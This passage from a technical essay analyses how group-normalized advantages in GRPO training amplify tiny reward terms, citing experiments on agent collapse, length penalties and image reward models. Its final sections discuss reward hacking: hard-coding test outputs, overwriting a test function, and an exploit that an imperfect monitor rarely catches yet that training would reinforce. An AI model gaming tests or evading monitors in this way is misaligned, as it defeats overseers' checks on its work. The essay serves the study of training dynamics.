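With a bonus of 1, the deviations and the standard deviation would all be 100 times larger, and the advantages would again be 1.73 and −0.58. A correct answer among three failures gets the same 1.73. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 for a bonus of any size.)

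*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that most implementations add a small constant to the divisor or skip groups with equal rewards to avoid dividing by zero. The constant rarely limits the effect of a bonus. With a constant of 0.000001, the bonus in this example would have to shrink to about 0.0000023 before the constant halved the advantages.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare how three algorithms treat the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO partly because the division gives extra weight to questions that a model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Under Dr. GRPO, the bonus of 0.01 gives an advantage of 0.0075, compared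 with 0.75 for a bonus of 1, so a small gain stays small. Liu, Chen and colleagues used a pass/fail reward for mathematics in their experiments and did not test small bonuses.

### When some attempts pass

The bonus matters much less if another attempt in the group passes. With rewards of 1, 0.01, 0 and 0, the passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73, the failure with the bonus −0.56 and the other failures −0.59. The gap between the failure with the bonus and the others is about 0.02, compared with 2.3 when all four attempts fail. Training also discourages the attempt that earned the bonus, because its advantage is negative.

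*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the same contrast for penalties on long answers. When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, the reward gap between them accounts for most of the spread, and the penalty has a steady but modest effect. When every answer in the group is wrong, only the penalty makes the rewards differ, and dividing by their small spread can create a runaway feedback loop.

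The divisor, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, varies little when pass/fail results dominate. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that it lies between 0.33 and 0.50, a factor of 1.51, in a group of eight with both passes and failures. The paper trains recommendation models and also considers a reward equal to the share of people who named an item. If 40 people responded, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify one person's vote 40-fold. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so the paper treats the 40-fold figure as a worst case.

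Small bonuses have the most influence on tasks that the policy almost always fails, because most groups for those tasks contain no pass. Exploiting a pass/fail verifier also gains the most on these tasks.

The same cancellation occurs on tasks the policy has mastered. *APR* (2026) considers groups of correct answers that differ only in length, where the division makes the size of the length penalty largely irrelevant. Such groups produce no update under a pure pass/fail reward, but any small extra reward term can produce a full-sized update.

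### A prediction reward worth at most 1% of success

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the cancellation on language-model agents that act over many steps. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent earned 10 for completing a task within 50 steps, earned nothing for failing, and lost 0.1 for an invalid action. Each group normally contained four attempts.

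Wang then added a small reward for prediction. At each step, the agent predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The reward was 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. Because rises and falls cancel over an episode, the total could not exceed 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

Wang's central proposition concerns groups in which every attempt fails. The reward for attempt *i* is

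*R*ᵢ = *C* + λ*s*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ,

where *C* is the task reward that all the attempts share, λ is the coefficient on the prediction reward, *s*ᵢ is the total change in the prediction score, and *p*ᵢ is the total penalty for invalid actions. If the prediction reward varies much more than the penalties, and its spread is also much larger than the constant in the divisor, the advantage approaches

(*s*ᵢ − mean of *s*) / (standard deviation of *s*).

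The coefficient λ cancels, so making the prediction reward smaller doesn't weaken the update until one of the conditions fails. If the penalties vary much more than the prediction reward, they determine the advantages instead.

In practice, the software normalized across individual steps rather than whole episodes. It pooled up to 200 steps from the four attempts, which made larger advantages possible. With the sample standard deviation, an advantage can't exceed 1.5 among four values, but it can reach about 14 among 200. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of about 5 to 9.

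The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose to 34.4% at training step 25, began to fall around step 45, and was zero by step 85. At the end of training, the agent's predictions were always correct, but it never completed a task and every episode ran to the 50-step limit.

Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and found that it repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent. The agent had learned to make its observations predictable by doing almost nothing new. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that acts to avoid surprise doesn't just stay in a dark room.

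Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and the advantages stayed about as large. At 0.01, the prediction reward for an episode was at most a thousandth of the reward for success. The collapse reinforced itself because more failures left more groups in which the prediction reward determined the update. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose from roughly half to 100%.

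The table shows the results for single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, tested on 140 games after training.

| Prediction reward | Treatment of groups | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Divide by the spread | 42.9% |
| Yes | Divide by the spread | 0.7% |
| Yes | Subtract the mean only | 52.9% |
| No | Subtract the mean only | 57.9% |
| Yes | Divide by the spread, drop groups where all attempts fail | 40.7% |

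Removing the division prevented the collapse, even with the prediction reward left unchanged. The two runs without division have overlapping 95% intervals, so the prediction reward had no clear effect there. Dropping the groups where every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, although it removed 23% to 77% of the samples at each step. That run scored close to the baseline in the 140-game test but about ten percentage points below it in the last checks during training.

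Results with other algorithms support the explanation. Training did not collapse with PPO, which uses a learned baseline, with RLOO, which compares attempts within a group without dividing by their spread, or with REINFORCE++, which normalizes over the whole batch. It did collapse with GiGPO, which divides by the spread within groups. After a collapse, the agent still solved nothing in 50 more steps with the division removed. Because every attempt failed, the task reward gave no information about how to succeed.

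Some small rewards did less damage. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% during training but never stayed at zero. The policy couldn't control the noise, so it had nothing to optimize. A reward for reporting confidence did not cause a collapse either, because the agent soon reported high confidence every time and the reward stopped varying. Even a varying reward that the policy could control did not always cause a collapse.

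The effect also appeared in WebShop, a simulated shopping task with a graded score. In the easier version, the prediction reward reduced success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%. Groups of complete failures don't form under this score, so Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction reward dominating in groups of attempts with similar scores. But the runs did not record how much each part of the reward contributed to the spread. Most comparisons rest on one run each, all the main results come from Qwen3 models, and the ALFWorld runs used a quarter of the usual training budget.

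### A length penalty and two ways to filter groups

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) found a similar failure in mathematics training. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, minus a penalty that rose with length to a maximum of 0.3 at 512 characters. Among wrong answers, the shortest therefore earned the most.

In Yu's example, the rewards in a group of wrong answers range from −0.30 to −0.05. Dividing by the spread gives advantages of up to about 1.4 in either direction, compared with 0.12 under Dr. GRPO, which skips this division. Yu calls the enlarged values "phantom advantages" because all the answers are wrong. Without the division, advantages reach about 0.7 in a group with both correct and wrong answers, so Dr. GRPO keeps the differences among failures comparatively small.

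Whether DAPO's filter prevents the problem depends on the metric it uses, because it discards groups in which every attempt has the same value on that metric. Filtering on correctness removes groups where all the answers are wrong, but filtering on total reward keeps such a group if the answers differ in length, because their rewards then differ. DAPO's published recipe uses correctness, but the software Yu tested lets users choose another metric.

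Yu trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for 40 steps, with five attempts per problem. The smaller model started at about 71.5% accuracy on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy after training, including the larger model's results on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Groups removed from the update | GSM8K, GRPO | GSM8K, Dr. GRPO | MATH, GRPO | MATH, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
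| None | 8.0% | 71.8% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% | 0% | 63.9% |
| All correct or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

The figures for GRPO on GSM8K are averages of four runs, and the others come from single runs. On GSM8K, the collapsed models gave answers of roughly 3 to 18 tokens, too short to work through a problem. When the maximum penalty was reduced to 0.1, accuracy still fell to 5.5% without a filter and 3.3% with the filter on total reward. Wang's experiments are a better test of very small terms, because a penalty of 0.1 is not tiny next to a reward of 1.

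These runs only set the advantages of filtered groups to zero, whereas DAPO also replaces the groups it discards. Yu therefore repeated the comparison in an official DAPO trainer, changing only the filtering metric. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0% with total reward and rose from 71.4% to 76.3% with correctness, and no warning appeared in either case. The trainer needed a second batch of attempts to replace discarded groups in 29 of 40 steps when filtering by correctness, but in none when filtering by total reward.

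Yu attributes the collapse to groups in which every answer is wrong, but the correctness filter also removes groups in which every answer is right. It removed 16 to 24 of the 32 groups in a typical batch, and a model that is right about 70% of the time can't have got every answer wrong in that many. The length penalty may therefore have caused part of the collapse by strongly favouring shorter correct answers, until the model stopped writing out the reasoning it needed. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the one Yu describes.

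A large advantage also isn't always harmful. When Yu reversed the length preference so that longer wrong answers scored higher, accuracy stayed between 73.6% and 75.4% in all three conditions. It stayed between 73.6% and 76.9% when wrong answers with the expected answer marker scored higher than those without it. A longer or better-formatted answer can still be correct, but an answer of a few tokens has almost no room for a solution. Each condition had only one run of 40 steps, so these results don't show that the rewards are safe over longer training.

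### Nearly equal scores in image generation

An earlier paper on image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported that learned reward models often give almost the same score to similar images made from one prompt. Dividing by the small spread in scores magnifies these slight differences into "illusory advantages". As training continued, the scores rose while the images became unnaturally dark under one reward model and oversaturated under another. On a test of how well images follow their prompts, training with the second reward model lowered the score from 61.3% to 58.8%.

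Wang and colleagues then rewarded each image by how often a judge preferred it to others in its group, and the score rose to 69.5%. The improvement may have come from more reliable judgments, so it doesn't show that amplification caused the earlier problem. The new method still divides by the spread, and images of nearly equal quality can still get very different win rates and large advantages.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division in group normalization more directly. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses in training with a learned reward for open-ended text. According to the paper, the division mostly amplifies errors in the scores when true differences in quality are small compared with those errors, and it has little effect when rewards are sparse and free of noise.

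### Which small gains training can ignore

These results contradict the general claim that gradient training ignores tiny gains, but the claim still holds for some rewards and algorithms. The gap between the two pink-car plans was 0.0009. If one attempt in a group of 16 earned a bonus of that size and the rewards were otherwise equal, its advantage would be 3.87 under GRPO, the same as if it were the only attempt to pass. Under Dr. GRPO, its advantage would be about 0.0008.

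But the reward for painting a car is pass/fail, so the better plan passes slightly more often rather than earning an extra 0.0009 on each attempt. Group normalization can enlarge small differences between the rewards in a group. However, if every attempt has a 99.9% chance of passing, about 98% of groups of 16 pass completely and produce no update, because all their rewards are the same.

Other variation in the group's rewards also limits the effect. In the LeetCode experiment, a failed program earned 0.5 if its format was correct and nothing otherwise. Suppose four failed programs earn 0.51, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where the extra 0.01 is a bonus. The missing format reward accounts for almost all of the spread, and the bonus raises the first program's advantage only from about 0.58 to 0.61. Random errors in a learned judge's scores would limit the bonus's effect in a similar way.

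Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a small gain stays small relative to larger differences elsewhere in the batch. The update may not stay small if those larger differences disappear. Many training runs use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts step sizes to the recent size of the gradient, and Yu found that Adam largely canceled out a change in the overall scale of the loss. If rewards within every group differed only by small bonuses for many successive batches, Adam could partly reverse Dr. GRPO's reduction in the size of the update.

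Wang and Yu studied small terms that designers had added to the reward, so applying their results to exploits of a restriction is an inference. The calculation is the same if an exploit earns partial credit. Suppose four programs each pass 14 of 20 tests, and one of them also hard-codes the output of a fifteenth. Its reward is 0.75 and the others earn 0.70, so its advantage is 1.73. If it instead overwrote the test function and earned a reward of 1, its advantage would still be 1.73. But honest programs usually pass different numbers of tests, which would reduce the advantage from the extra 0.05.

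Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the size of a penalty. For example, an exploit might add 0.01 to the reward of a failed attempt, but a monitor catches it 1% of the time and subtracts 2. On average, the exploit lowers the reward by about 0.01. If exactly one of four otherwise equal attempts uses it, its advantage is 1.73 when undetected and −1.73 when caught, for an average of about 1.70. GRPO would then strongly reinforce an exploit that lowers expected reward, whereas Dr. GRPO would on average discourage it. Neither Wang nor Yu tested such a case, and a successful honest attempt in the same group would greatly reduce the advantage of an undetected exploit.
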